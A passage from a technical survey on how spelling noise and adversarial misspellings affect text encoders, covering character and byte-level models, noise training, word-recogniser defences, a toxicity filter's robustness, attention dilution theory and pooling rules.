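| Swaps | 19.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 |
| Flips | 16.1 | 21.7 | 22.5 | 27.1 |
| Scrambled words | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 20.0 |
| Mixture, half of it clean | 21.9 | 21.1 | 25.6 | 28.5 |

When trained on clean data, the character system kept 81% of its score under swaps, and the word-piece system kept 63%. The word-piece system scored higher on only one noisy test, the mixture. That result looks odd because the clean-trained character system scored 21.1 on the mixture, while the weighted average of its scores on the mixture's parts is about 25. For both systems trained on noise, the mixture score is within 0.1 of that average.

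Tao and colleagues measured the mechanism behind the word-piece losses by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the token sequence of clean text into that of noisy text. With the tokenizer of two common sentence encoders, replacing one character in ten changed the sequence by 72% of its length, while deleting one word in ten changed it by 9%. For a character-level model, replacing one character in ten would change the sequence by 10%. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, likewise found that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those that use small pieces.

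Belinkov and Bisk applied much heavier noise to text from TED talks. They swapped two inner letters in every word of at least four letters, or replaced one letter in every word with an adjacent letter on the keyboard. They also collected human misspellings from Wikipedia edits and essays by language learners, which gave them errors for about 40% of the words in the German test text. All the systems in the table were trained on clean text.

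| System, German to English | Clean | Swaps | Neighbouring key | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution over characters | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Characters throughout (char2char) | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Word pieces (Nematus) | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| Averaged characters (meanChar) | 27.53 | 27.53 | 3.34 | 9.41 |

Swapping letters within a word does not affect the averaged model, because an average ignores order. But typing errors that hit the wrong key lower its score more than the convolutional model's, and it also scores about seven points lower on clean text. On Czech it barely worked, scoring 3.73 on clean text. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that Czech word forms are too complex for it.

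The advantage of characters over word pieces shrinks on human errors. In German, the convolutional model kept 40% of its score on clean text and the word-piece system kept 31%. In Czech, the convolutional model kept 39% and the word-piece system 40%. Human errors did less damage overall than artificial ones, partly because they affected fewer words.

BLEU measures how well a system translates the sentence, which is only indirect evidence of how far a sentence vector would move. A translation system may also repair some of the damage in its decoder, which a plain sentence encoder doesn't have.

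### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

A character-level model can learn to handle almost any noise that occurs in its training text, but this may not carry over to other kinds of noise. To test this, Belinkov and Bisk retrained their convolutional model on French text with different kinds of errors and tested each version on every kind.

| Training text | Clean | Swaps | Fully scrambled | Neighbouring key | Human errors |
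|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swaps | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Fully scrambled | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Neighbouring key | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambled, key and human mixed | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on scrambled words also protects against swaps, which are a mild form of scrambling, but training on swaps does not protect against full scrambling. Both kinds of training lower the score on text with wrong keys, from 8.3 to 4.9 or 3.1. Only training on a mixture gives good results on everything, though it lowers the score on clean text by 5.5 points.

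A convolution's filters usually depend on letter order, but a filter that gives equal weights to all six positions just adds up the letters in its window, so it can cope with scrambled letters. Belinkov and Bisk measured how much each filter's weights varied across positions and found far less variation after training on scrambled words than after training on wrong keys or human errors. Training on scrambled words had in effect turned the convolution into something close to meanChar, which explains why it became worse at handling wrong letters.

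The result for human errors is weaker than it looks. Belinkov and Bisk took the errors in the training and test texts from the same list, which has about 2.7 misspellings for each French word it covers. They report that the share of test words absent from training was about the same with human errors as in clean text, so most of the test misspellings must also have occurred in training. The model may have learned them as extra vocabulary, as skip-gram did with "myslef", and might do no better than the others on new misspellings.

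Training on artificial noise did not prepare the model for human errors in this experiment. To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk examined about forty German errors. A third were phonetic misspellings, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were missing letters. None of their artificial noise was designed to produce either kind.

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) used the same translation benchmark, with a convolutional character encoder inside a transformer, and found that training on artificial noise did help with human misspellings, especially when there were many of them. Tao and colleagues found that the benefit carried over between even less similar kinds of noise. On their measure of how far noise shifts a model's output, character noise scored 0.30 without noisy training and 0.17 after training on either character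 noise or word noise. The lack of carry-over in 2017 was therefore probably due to the particular errors and model, but it is still a good reason to test on errors absent from the training text.

### Letters inside Korean syllables

A Korean encoder can treat either letters or syllable blocks as characters. Each block contains an initial consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. *KOMBO* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) starts from the letters and rebuilds the blocks inside the model. A small transformer and a recurrent layer first add some context. The model then sums the vectors of the initial consonant and the vowel, combines the result with the final consonant using a small convolution, and passes one vector per syllable to a standard BERT network.

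Kim and colleagues compared this with BERT models that used other units. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as in SNLI. The right-hand columns give accuracy at a typo rate of 40%.

| Input units | Clean | Added letter | Neighbouring key | Swap | Dropped letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces that respect grammar | 73.8 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 54.4 | 54.9 |
| Whole syllables | 72.6 | 66.9 | 64.6 | 54.8 | 54.7 |
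| Letters, without merging | 64.7 | 60.5 | 61.4 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Letters, merged into syllables | 73.8 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 54.5 | 54.9 |

The encoder that merges letters matches the best word-piece encoder on clean text and beats it by six points on wrong-key typos, but it has no advantage on swapped or dropped letters. This is probably because a wrong letter leaves the rest of its syllable in place, while a swapped or missing letter can break up the syllable that the merging step relies on. In English, swaps were the easiest errors for an encoder that ignores letter order, so character-level encoders can differ in which typos they handle well.

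The model that used unmerged letters lost only 3.4 points of accuracy when the text contained wrong keystrokes, the least of any model, but it was still less accurate than KOMBO because it started nine points behind. The newest methods in the comparison are from 2022, so it is less current than its date suggests.

### When someone chooses the misspelling

These tests all use random noise. Character-level encoders lose their advantage when an attacker chooses the edit. In the first comparison of input formats by Pruthi and colleagues, a crude word-level classifier withstood attack better than both BERT and a character-level model. The results for each kind of edit help explain why. The table gives accuracy on film reviews after the attacker has tried every permitted edit of each kind.

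| Input to the classifier | One swap | One dropped letter | One neighbouring key | One added letter | Any one edit | Any two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 64.3 | 63.7 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| Words and characters | 63.9 | 62.8 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| Characters only | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 64.1 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 46.2 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

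BERT and the word-level model perform almost equally under swaps, but are fourteen points apart when the attacker may add a letter. The attacker may change only the inner letters of a word, so "helpful" has four different swaps, five deletions and 151 different additions of one of the 26 letters. The word-level model turns all 151 additions into the same unknown-word token, while the other three models keep them distinct.

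Pruthi and colleagues turn this into a measure called sensitivity. Let $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ be all the versions of a sentence $s$ that an attacker can make with one kind of edit. Let $W$ be any spelling correction applied first, and let $V$ turn the corrected text into the classifier's input. Then

$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\bigl(V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))\bigr)}{n}\right],$$

where $\#_u$ counts distinct values. Sensitivity is the share of the attacker's edits that produce different inputs, averaged over sentences. This is a narrower idea than oversensitivity, because it counts distinct inputs without asking how much the output changes.

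Without any correction, a character-level model has a sensitivity of 100%. A word-level model's sensitivity to added letters in "helpful" is 1/151, or 0.7%. Its sensitivity to swapped letters in the same word is 1/4, or 25%, although the attacker still gets only one distinct input. The measure therefore compares models fairly under one kind of edit, but it can mislead when used to compare kinds of edit.

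### Why the two sets of results agree

A test with random noise measures the average effect of edits, but an attacker needs only the worst one. The attacker's chance of finding a harmful edit depends on how often edits do harm and how many different results they can produce.

In the hotel sentence, Pruthi and colleagues' rules would allow edits to "staff", "hotel", "helpful" and "today", because the other words are too short or too common. Adding one letter to one of these words gives 454 different sentences. A word-level model turns these into only five different inputs. Four have the unknown-word token in place of one of the four words, and the fifth has "hostel", which is a real word.

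Suppose that each distinct input flips the word-level model's label with a probability of 10% and the character-level model's with a probability of only 1%. If the flips were independent, an attacker would succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.99^{454} \approx 99\% .$$

The character-level model would be ten times steadier against a single random distinct input, but an attacker would still succeed against it far more often. The true gap is smaller because real flips are not independent, since inputs that differ by one letter tend to get similar outputs. An encoder that responds smoothly to small changes in spelling does well under random noise because most of its responses are nearly right, but an attacker can exploit the few that are not.

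Training on noisy text also helps more against random noise than against chosen edits. It repaired most of the damage from random noise in the translation and tagging tests. But when Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on an equal number of randomly misspelled reviews, its accuracy under one edit chosen to fool it fell from 45.8% to 41.0%. Training on misspellings that had fooled the model raised it only to 47.0%. The models had learned their training examples well but failed when other words were attacked.

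### Putting a word recogniser in front

A better defence reduces the number of distinct inputs. Pruthi and colleagues put a model in front of the classifier to predict the intended words. It encodes each word with the semi-character code and processes the whole sentence in both directions with a recurrent network. For each word, it predicts one of 10,000 words or marks the word as unknown. They trained it on film reviews to which they had added random misspellings.

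They tried three ways of handling words that the recogniser cannot identify. The sensitivity figures apply to classifiers that read characters or word pieces, and all figures are percentages.

| Treatment of unknown words | Words recognised wrongly | Sensitivity | BERT accuracy, one chosen edit | BERT accuracy, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the word on unchanged | 10.2 | 30.3 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
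| Consult a recogniser with 78,000 words | 6.9 | 14.7 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Replace the word with "a" | 10.6 | 11.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Replacing unknown words with "a" protected BERT better than the most accurate recogniser did, even though it caused more recognition errors. It left the attacker fewer distinct results to work with, and it raised accuracy under one attacker-chosen edit from 45.8% to 75.0%. The word-level classifier is a useful check because its sensitivity is lowest under two treatments, passing unknown words through and replacing them with "a". Both reached 63.2%, compared with 59.6% for the more accurate recogniser.

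Swapping letters to turn "helpful" into "hlepful" leaves the semi-character code unchanged, so the recogniser's output is the same for both. When the recogniser replaced unknown words with "a", BERT's accuracy was 88.3% on clean reviews and stayed there after one or two chosen swaps. When it passed unknown words through instead, the misspelling reached BERT, and accuracy fell to 85.5% after one swap. Added letters and wrong keys do change the code, so the defence is incomplete.

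The recogniser lowers accuracy on clean text. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.3% to 88.3%. On a sample of 200 sentence pairs, its accuracy at detecting paraphrases fell from 89.0% to 84.0%, partly because the recogniser replaced correctly spelled names. A name can be the only difference between two sentences, so the defence against oversensitivity causes undersensitivity here. Passing unknown words through unchanged kept accuracy on clean text at 89.0% and still gave 84.5% after one chosen edit, so it may suit such a task better.

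An ordinary spelling checker also helps, but less. After The Deadline, an open-source checker that takes context into account, brought BERT's accuracy to 67.0% under one chosen edit of any kind. Belinkov and Bisk ran Google's spelling checker on text with human errors before translating it. This raised the BLEU score for French from 16.7 to 21.4, far below the 43.3 for clean text, and slightly lowered the score for Czech.

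### Byte-level models and a deployed toxicity filter

Xue and colleagues reported that ByT5 was significantly more robust to noise than a comparable word-piece model. Byte-level models have not replaced word-piece models, largely because they process sequences several times longer. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) describes byte-level models as still having difficulty matching word-piece models in training efficiency and performance on later tasks.

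Content moderation is a natural use for them, because people who want to evade a filter misspell words on purpose. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a byte-level model for Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. The model uses a design called Charformer, which learns to group bytes instead of relying on a fixed tokenizer:

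1. A convolution runs over the byte vectors, and the model cuts the sequence into consecutive blocks of one, two, three and four bytes.
2. It pools each block into one vector and gives it a score.
3. At each position, it turns the scores of the four blocks that cover the position into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the blocks.
4. It averages neighbouring positions in pairs, which halves the length of the sequence.

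The result goes through an ordinary transformer, and the vector at an added first token represents the comment. A swap leaves the other bytes in the same blocks, but dropping a letter shifts every later byte by one place, which changes how the rest of the comment is divided into blocks. The learned weights may compensate for much of this.

Lees and colleagues tested the model on English comments in which they changed each letter with a probability of up to 50%, keeping the text readable to a person. An "a" might become "4" or "@", and a vowel might disappear. They scored the models by the probability that a toxic comment ranks above a harmless one. All the models scored similarly on unchanged comments and got worse as the rate rose, but the byte-level model scored higher than the other three at every rate above zero. After further training on comments with 30% of the letters changed, it recovered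 fully, to 86.0%, while a small multilingual word-piece model reached 84.5%, about two points below its original score.

This test imitates the disguises that people use, but it picks the replacements at random. Someone who rewrites a comment until the score drops is acting like Pruthi and colleagues' attacker, and has many different inputs to try against the byte-level model. The models it was compared with differed in training data as well as input units, so its lead may not come entirely from reading bytes.

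On ordinary comments, the advantage depended on the language. Averaged over twelve languages, the version that Jigsaw deployed scored 91.9%, against 84.0% for a BERT model with a vocabulary built from online comments. In English, BERT scored slightly higher, 98.2% against 97.7%.

Jigsaw deployed the model in its Perspective service in December 2021 for ten new languages, with a median response time of about 200 milliseconds. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw cites falling demand for a standalone tool as a reason and mentions no fault in the byte-level model. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research, so its closure also removes a common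 reference point for comparing new filters.

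## How attention and the choice of pooling change the effect

A transformer encoder uses attention to mix its token vectors by context before pooling them, whether the tokens are words, word pieces or bytes. The formulas for static embeddings then fail, because they depend on the vectors of unchanged words staying the same and cancelling, and editing one word can change those vectors too.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the movement of token $i$'s vector, and let the edit be at position $k$. With mean pooling,

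$$m' - m = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\Delta_k + \sum_{i \neq k} \Delta_i\Bigr).$$

With static vectors, the edit doesn't move the other tokens' vectors, so the sum over those tokens is zero and the $1/n$ rule holds. In the hotel sentence, replacing "helpful" moved that word's vector by 0.77 and the mean by 0.077. Suppose attention also moves each of the other nine vectors by 0.1. If they all move in the same direction as the edited word's vector, the mean moves by 0.167, more than twice as far. If they all move in the opposite direction, it moves by only 0.013. If all ten movements are at right angles to each other, it moves by 0.083, barely more than with static vectors.

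Length may not dilute the effect of an edit at all. If one word in a 100-word text is edited and the other 99 vectors each move by 0.1 in the same direction as the edited word's vector, the mean moves by 0.107, about fourteen times as far as the static formula predicts. The effect is diluted only if the other vectors move less as the text gets longer.

The position of the edit can also matter. In BERT, each token attends to the whole sentence. Developers also build encoders from decoder models, the type behind most chatbots, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In these encoders, changing "helpful", the ninth of ten words, leaves the first eight vectors unchanged, while changing "staff", the second word, can alter nine.

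### One changed word in a long text

Michael Hahn's 2020 paper *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* gives conditions under which the other vectors do move less in longer texts. Attention gives token $j$ a score $a_j$ and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{a_i}} .$$

If all scores lie between $-A$ and $A$, no weight can exceed $e^{2A}/n$. The effect of one changed symbol then stays small through the layers:

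1. In the first layer, the edited position changes by a fixed amount. Every other position receives that change with a weight of at most $e^{2A}/n$, so it moves by an amount of order $1/n$.
2. In the next layer, every other position again receives the large change with a weight of order $1/n$. It also receives the small changes from the rest of the text, and their weighted average is still of order $1/n$.
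3. The same reasoning applies to each further layer. The constant grows, but with a fixed number of layers the total stays of order $1/n$.

Under these conditions, an edit anywhere other than the position the program reads changes the output there by $O(1/n)$, so reading a single position does not avoid dilution. If the edited token moves by $\delta$ and each of the others by at most $C/n$, the mean moves by less than $(\delta + C)/n$. The $1/n$ rule therefore still holds for the mean, with a larger constant.

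The argument assumes that the model's parameters stay fixed as the text grows, that the inputs and scores are bounded, and that the steps between attention layers cannot magnify a small difference without limit. It is also of little use for short texts, because the constant $e^{2A}$ can be huge. With $A = 5$, it is about 22,000, so the limit on an attention weight falls below 1 only in texts longer than about 22,000 tokens.

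If one word's attention score is 3 higher than every other word's, and the other scores are equal, that word gets 69% of the attention in a ten-word sentence, 17% in a text of 100 words and 2% in a text of 1,000. In the hotel sentence, a token that gives "helpful" 69% of its attention would reflect most of the edit.

Hahn used the result to show that transformers of this kind have trouble with tasks in which every symbol matters, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that solves this task perfectly at every length. An output that changes by only $1/n$ can still cross a boundary, just as a small movement of the mean did with the linear classifier. They also used layer normalization, which rescales each vector by its own spread, to magnify the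 shrinking difference and make the model confident. For tasks that depend on one position, they proposed multiplying the scores by $\log n$ so that attention stays concentrated on that position in long texts. Keeping 69% of the attention on one word requires a score advantage of 5.4 in a text of 100 words, compared with 3 in a sentence of ten.

Hahn returned to the question with Mark Rofin in the 2024 paper *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They argue that transformers can represent functions that respond to changes at many positions but are unlikely to learn them, because the required parameter settings are isolated points that training rarely finds.

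*Transformers need glasses!*, a 2024 paper by Federico Barbero and colleagues, describes a related problem in decoder models. It compares inputs that differ only in how many times the final token is repeated. If the influence of position information fades with distance, the vectors at the last token become arbitrarily close as the input grows. Because computers store these vectors with limited precision, rounding eventually makes them identical, and the model cannot distinguish the inputs. The paper connects this to errors in counting and copying. This is a risk for encoders that use the last token's vector as the sentence vector, but the proof covers repeated tokens in long inputs, which is very different from replacing "helpful" with "rude" in a short sentence.

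### A shift that does not change the answer

In short texts, an edit can leave a clear trace at the last token even when the model still answers correctly. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, put typing errors into 35,030 Korean multiple-choice questions. Errors in a quarter of the syllables lowered the accuracy of the four language models they tested by up to ten percentage points, while deleting a quarter of the spaces had almost no effect.

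They then compared the last-token vectors of clean and misspelled questions from a separate set on general knowledge. For each layer $l$ they computed

$$J(l) = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{typo}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{clean}}) + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_{\text{typo}})},$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector of a group and the trace of $\Sigma$ measures how widely the group is spread. They used the layer with the highest score for the rest of the analysis.

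Any difference might arise just because typos push the model into the state it is in when it gets a question wrong. Lee and Lee tested this by comparing two directions, both starting from the average of clean questions that the model answered correctly. The first led to the average of clean questions that it answered wrongly, and the second, the typo direction, led to the average of misspelled questions. Misspelled questions shifted along the typo direction whether or not the model answered them correctly.

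Some of that shift is built into the method, since Lee and Lee calculated the typo direction from misspelled questions. A linear classifier that they trained to recognize misspelled questions from their last-token vectors is more convincing. They trained it on three kinds of letter-level error and tested it on a fourth, in questions from the other collection. Averaged over the four kinds, it scored a misspelled question higher than a clean one 90.5% to 94.3% of the time, depending on the model. Swapped letters were the easiest to detect and missing final consonants the hardest, probably because dropping one always leaves a valid syllable.

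Distance from the clean vector is therefore a poor measure of harm, as it was for the linear classifier on averaged vectors. But these were general language models, and training an encoder on sentence pairs may shrink the shift.

### Worst-case limits for four pooling rules

Pooling decides how much of the movement in the token vectors reaches the sentence vector. Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, derived limits for four common rules. Their Theorem 4.2 covers a transformer with one layer, bounded inputs and a stable variant of layer normalization. It defines a model $f$ as $(\epsilon, \sigma, \gamma)$-expressive if the probability that an input within distance $\epsilon$ of the original produces an output more than $\sigma$ away is at most $\gamma$. The theorem then gives

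$$\gamma = g(n) \cdot \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\left(\frac{d}{d-1}\right)^2 C_1 C_2 ,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates, $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the attention and feed-forward parts of the network, and $g(n)$ depends on the pooling rule.

The word "expressive" is misleading here, because the definition describes stability. A model that gave every text the same vector would satisfy it with $\gamma = 0$. Elsewhere in the paper, Ennadir and colleagues use the word in its ordinary sense and write that sum pooling, which has a much higher limit than mean pooling, increases expressivity. A high limit permits large movements, but it does not show that they happen or that they reflect differences in meaning.

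The factors come from treating pooling as multiplication by a vector of weights. The mean has $n$ weights of $1/n$, which give the vector a Euclidean length of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The sum has $n$ weights of 1 and length $\sqrt{n}$. A single-position readout has one weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its length is 1. The maximum needs a separate argument because it can select a different token for each coordinate.

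All four factors are for a perturbation of fixed total size, spread over the tokens in whatever way moves the pooled vector most. If only one token vector moves, by a distance $\delta$, the pooled vector moves much less. The table gives both cases for ten tokens with at least ten coordinates each, in multiples of $\delta$.

| Pooling | Factor $g(n)$ | Limit for any perturbation of size $\delta$ | Movement when one token changes |
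|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Sum | $\sqrt{n}$ | 3.16 | 1 |
| Single position | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Maximum | $\sqrt{\min(n, d)}$ | 3.16 | at most 1 |

The mean reaches its limit when all ten vectors move by the same small amount in the same direction, and the maximum reaches its limit when each token moves along a different coordinate, one where it has the largest value. With static vectors, neither pattern can occur because a one-word edit moves only one token. Attention could produce something closer to these patterns by moving every token.

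It is tempting to conclude from $1/\sqrt{n}$ that a mean-pooled transformer becomes steadier as texts get longer. The theorem does not show this, because the shared constant also depends on length:

$$C_1 = 1 + \lVert W_O \rVert \sqrt{H} \max_h \left[ \lVert W^{V,h} \rVert \left( \frac{4n}{\sqrt{d/H}} B^2 \lVert W^{Q,h} \rVert \lVert W^{K,h} \rVert + 1 \right) \right].$$

$H$ is the number of attention heads (attention mechanisms that run in parallel), $B$ bounds the inputs, and the $W$ are learned matrices. Since $C_1$ grows roughly in proportion to $n$, the whole limit grows as $\sqrt{n}$ for the mean, $n$ for a single position and $n^{3/2}$ for the sum. Going from ten tokens to a thousand makes the limit for the mean about ten times as high.

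Two other forms of attention have a smaller $C_1$. If attention scores depend on the distance between vectors, $C_1$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}\log n$, so the limit for the mean grows only as $\log n$. If each token attends only to a window of fixed size, $C_1$ does not depend on $n$, so the limit for the mean falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

This does not contradict Hahn's $O(1/n)$ bound, which applies when a single symbol changes, because the theorem covers perturbations spread over the whole text. The theorem's exact constant may be wrong, though. The proof bounds the effect of one token on another separately for each pair, then takes the largest of these bounds as the limit for all tokens together, which is not valid for matrices in general.

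### How the pooling rules performed

Ennadir and colleagues added random noise to the inputs and measured how far the pooled vectors moved. Sum pooling was highly sensitive to small amounts of noise, while mean pooling stayed stable. They also made four variants of a sentence, two by replacing adjectives with similar words and two by using unrelated words. They took the results to support the view that rules such as sum pooling capture subtle differences better.

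As with static vectors, using the sum instead of the mean only multiplies every distance in these tests by $n$, so it does not make a synonym easier to tell apart from an unrelated word.

Ennadir and colleagues also compared the pooling rules on language tasks. They kept each network fixed and trained only a linear layer and any pooling weights. The table shows the rank correlation with human similarity ratings on STS-B and the tweet classification accuracy for BERT and for Mistral-7B, a decoder model.

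| Pooling | STS-B, BERT | STS-B, Mistral | Tweets, BERT | Tweets, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single position | 0.587 | 0.514 | 67.6% | 56.7% |
| Mean | 0.713 | 0.635 | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| Sum | 0.714 | 0.634 | 65.4% | 64.2% |
| Maximum | 0.695 | 0.449 | 67.1% | 64.9% |
| Mean with learned position weights | 0.727 | 0.653 | 69.6% | 67.3% |
| Attention pooling | 0.703 | 0.452 | 69.5% | 46.6% |

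The mean and the sum tie on STS-B, which scores pairs by cosine similarity, as the static calculation predicted. They differ on tweets, where a classifier takes the vector directly as input. That gap may come from training, since Ennadir and colleagues used the same learning rate for vectors of very different lengths.

The single position did clearly better than the mean only at predicting the next token, where GPT-2 scored 84.6% with the single position and 38.8% with the mean. GPT-2 learned to do this task from that position, so the result is weak evidence about where to find a summary of a sentence.

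Their test of deliberate attacks used images. An image classifier divides a picture into patches and pools the patch vectors much as a text encoder pools token vectors. The attack, FGSM, uses the gradient to shift every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the error. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two image collections, for shifts of 3/255 and 8/255 of the brightness range.

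| Pooling | CIFAR-10, 3/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 3/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single position | 18.6 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 44.0 |
| Mean | 18.9 | 28.2 | 32.4 | 41.4 |
| Sum | 10.9 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Maximum | 20.3 | 26.0 | 31.8 | 38.1 |
| Mean with learned position weights | 16.9 | 25.6 | 31.6 | 40.5 |
| Attention pooling | 13.9 | 14.4 | 29.5 | 32.9 |

Sum pooling was the hardest to attack, although the theorem gives it a far higher limit than the mean. It may not be safer, however. The attack's success rate hardly changes when each pixel may be shifted almost three times as far, which suggests that the attack was not finding useful directions. A classifier on summed vectors can produce such extreme scores that the gradient nearly vanishes, which leaves FGSM with little information about how to change the input. An attack that does not use gradients would be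 a better test.

Even a reliable ranking on images might not carry over to text. FGSM changes every part of the input slightly, whereas a word edit replaces one token vector with a possibly distant one and leaves the other input vectors unchanged. The distribution of changes also matters for typos. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that averaging over positions reduced the effect of clustered typos more than that of typos spread through the text.

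### What averaging discards

Very different sets of token vectors can have the same mean. For example, two tokens at (1, 1) and (1, −1) average to (1, 0), and so do two tokens that are both at (1, 0). A one-word edit always changes the mean of static vectors, but it can leave the mean of contextual vectors unchanged if the other tokens' vectors shift in a way that cancels the edit.

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how much information encoders lose in averaging. They describe the token vectors of a text by their mean $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how far and in which directions the vectors spread around the mean. After scaling each text so that its mean has length 1, they compute two distances between a pair of texts:

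$$d_\mu = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}{4}, \qquad d_\Sigma = \frac{1}{4}\operatorname{tr}\Bigl(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\bigl(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Bigr).$$

Their measure of collapse, SOCM, is

$$\text{SOCM} = (1 - d_\mu)\, d_\Sigma .$$

SOCM is high when two texts have nearly the same mean but differently spread tokens. It ranges from 0 to 1 as long as the spread is not too large. In the example above, the means are equal, so $d_\mu = 0$. One covariance is zero and the other has a trace of 1, so $d_\Sigma$ and SOCM are both 0.25.

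Hara and colleagues drew 1,000 texts from Wikipedia and averaged SOCM over all 499,500 pairs. They compared pretrained models with encoders that other researchers had made from those models by contrastive fine-tuning, which trains a model to give related texts similar vectors and unrelated texts different ones.

| Pretrained model | SOCM before | SOCM after contrastive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
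| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE 0.193, E5-base 0.029, GTE-base 0.018 |
| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM-L12-v2 0.313, E5-small 0.099, GTE-small 0.055 |
| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet-base-v2 0.100 |
| nomic-bert-2048 | 0.139 | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 0.122 |

Seven of the eight fine-tuned encoders showed less collapse than the models they were fine-tuned from. The exception was all-MiniLM-L12-v2, and the improvement was slight for the encoders based on MPNet and nomic-bert.

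Fine-tuned encoders lose less in averaging because the token vectors within each text lie closer together, leaving less spread to discard. Hara and colleagues trace this to the balance between attention and the residual connection in each layer. Attention pulls the tokens together by giving each one a weighted average of the same vectors, while the residual connection keeps them apart by adding back each token's earlier vector. In both BERT and GTE-base, attention tended to pull tokens together in every layer. But in the last layer of GTE-base, the residual connection added back almost no spread relative to the length of the mean, while in BERT it added more.

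A possible cause is that contrastive training computes its loss only on the averaged vector. Information in a single token has little effect on the loss unless it shows up in the average, so training may spread that information across the tokens. Hara and colleagues propose this explanation but leave a proof for later work.

Concentration of the token vectors changes how an edit spreads. If every token in a text had the same vector, the mean, the maximum and the vector at any position would be identical. An edit would move all the tokens together or none of them, so mean pooling's division by $n$ would no longer dilute it. Real encoders only approach this state, but the closer they get, the more the effect of "rude" depends on attention rather than pooling.

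An encoder can have low collapse and still barely respond to a one-word change. If "helpful" becomes "rude" and hardly any token vector moves, both the means and the covariances stay almost the same. The collapse measure, SOCM, is then close to zero, even though the token vectors don't reflect the reversal in meaning. SOCM detects only information that the token vectors contain and averaging loses. It was tested on random pairs of texts, which rarely differ in only one word.

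Among the twelve models, those with lower SOCM tended to score higher on MTEB, a collection of 41 embedding tasks (rank correlation −0.68). This is weak evidence that avoiding collapse improves performance, because the twelve include the pretrained models, which were not trained for these tasks, and several of the encoders share a starting point.

### Giving some words more weight

Contrastive training also changes which words matter most. Hiroto Kurita and colleagues examined this in the 2023 paper *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*. They used two measures of how informative a word $w$ is. One is its self-information, $-\log P(w)$, which is high for rare words. The other is the information gain

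$$\sum_{w'} P(w' \mid w) \log \frac{P(w' \mid w)}{P(w')},$$

which is high if the presence of $w$ says a lot about which other words $w'$ occur in the sentence.

Kurita and colleagues estimated each word's contribution to the sentence vector with two standard attribution methods, integrated gradients and SHAP. More informative words contributed more, and contrastive fine-tuning strengthened this pattern. The encoders had learned a weighting similar to SIF. An edit to "helpful" should therefore change the sentence vector more than an edit to "the", even with plain mean pooling. The common word "not" could again receive too little weight, although attention may let it change the vectors of the words it negates.

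Adaptive pooling makes such weights explicit and lets them depend on the text. Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, divides the vectors into signal, which matters for the task, and noise, which does not. The best pooled vector, the one with the smallest average squared distance to the signal vectors, is their mean. Averaging all the vectors produces it only if there is no noise or the noise has the same mean as the signal. Maximum pooling produces it only if there is a single signal vector and that vector has the largest value in every coordinate.

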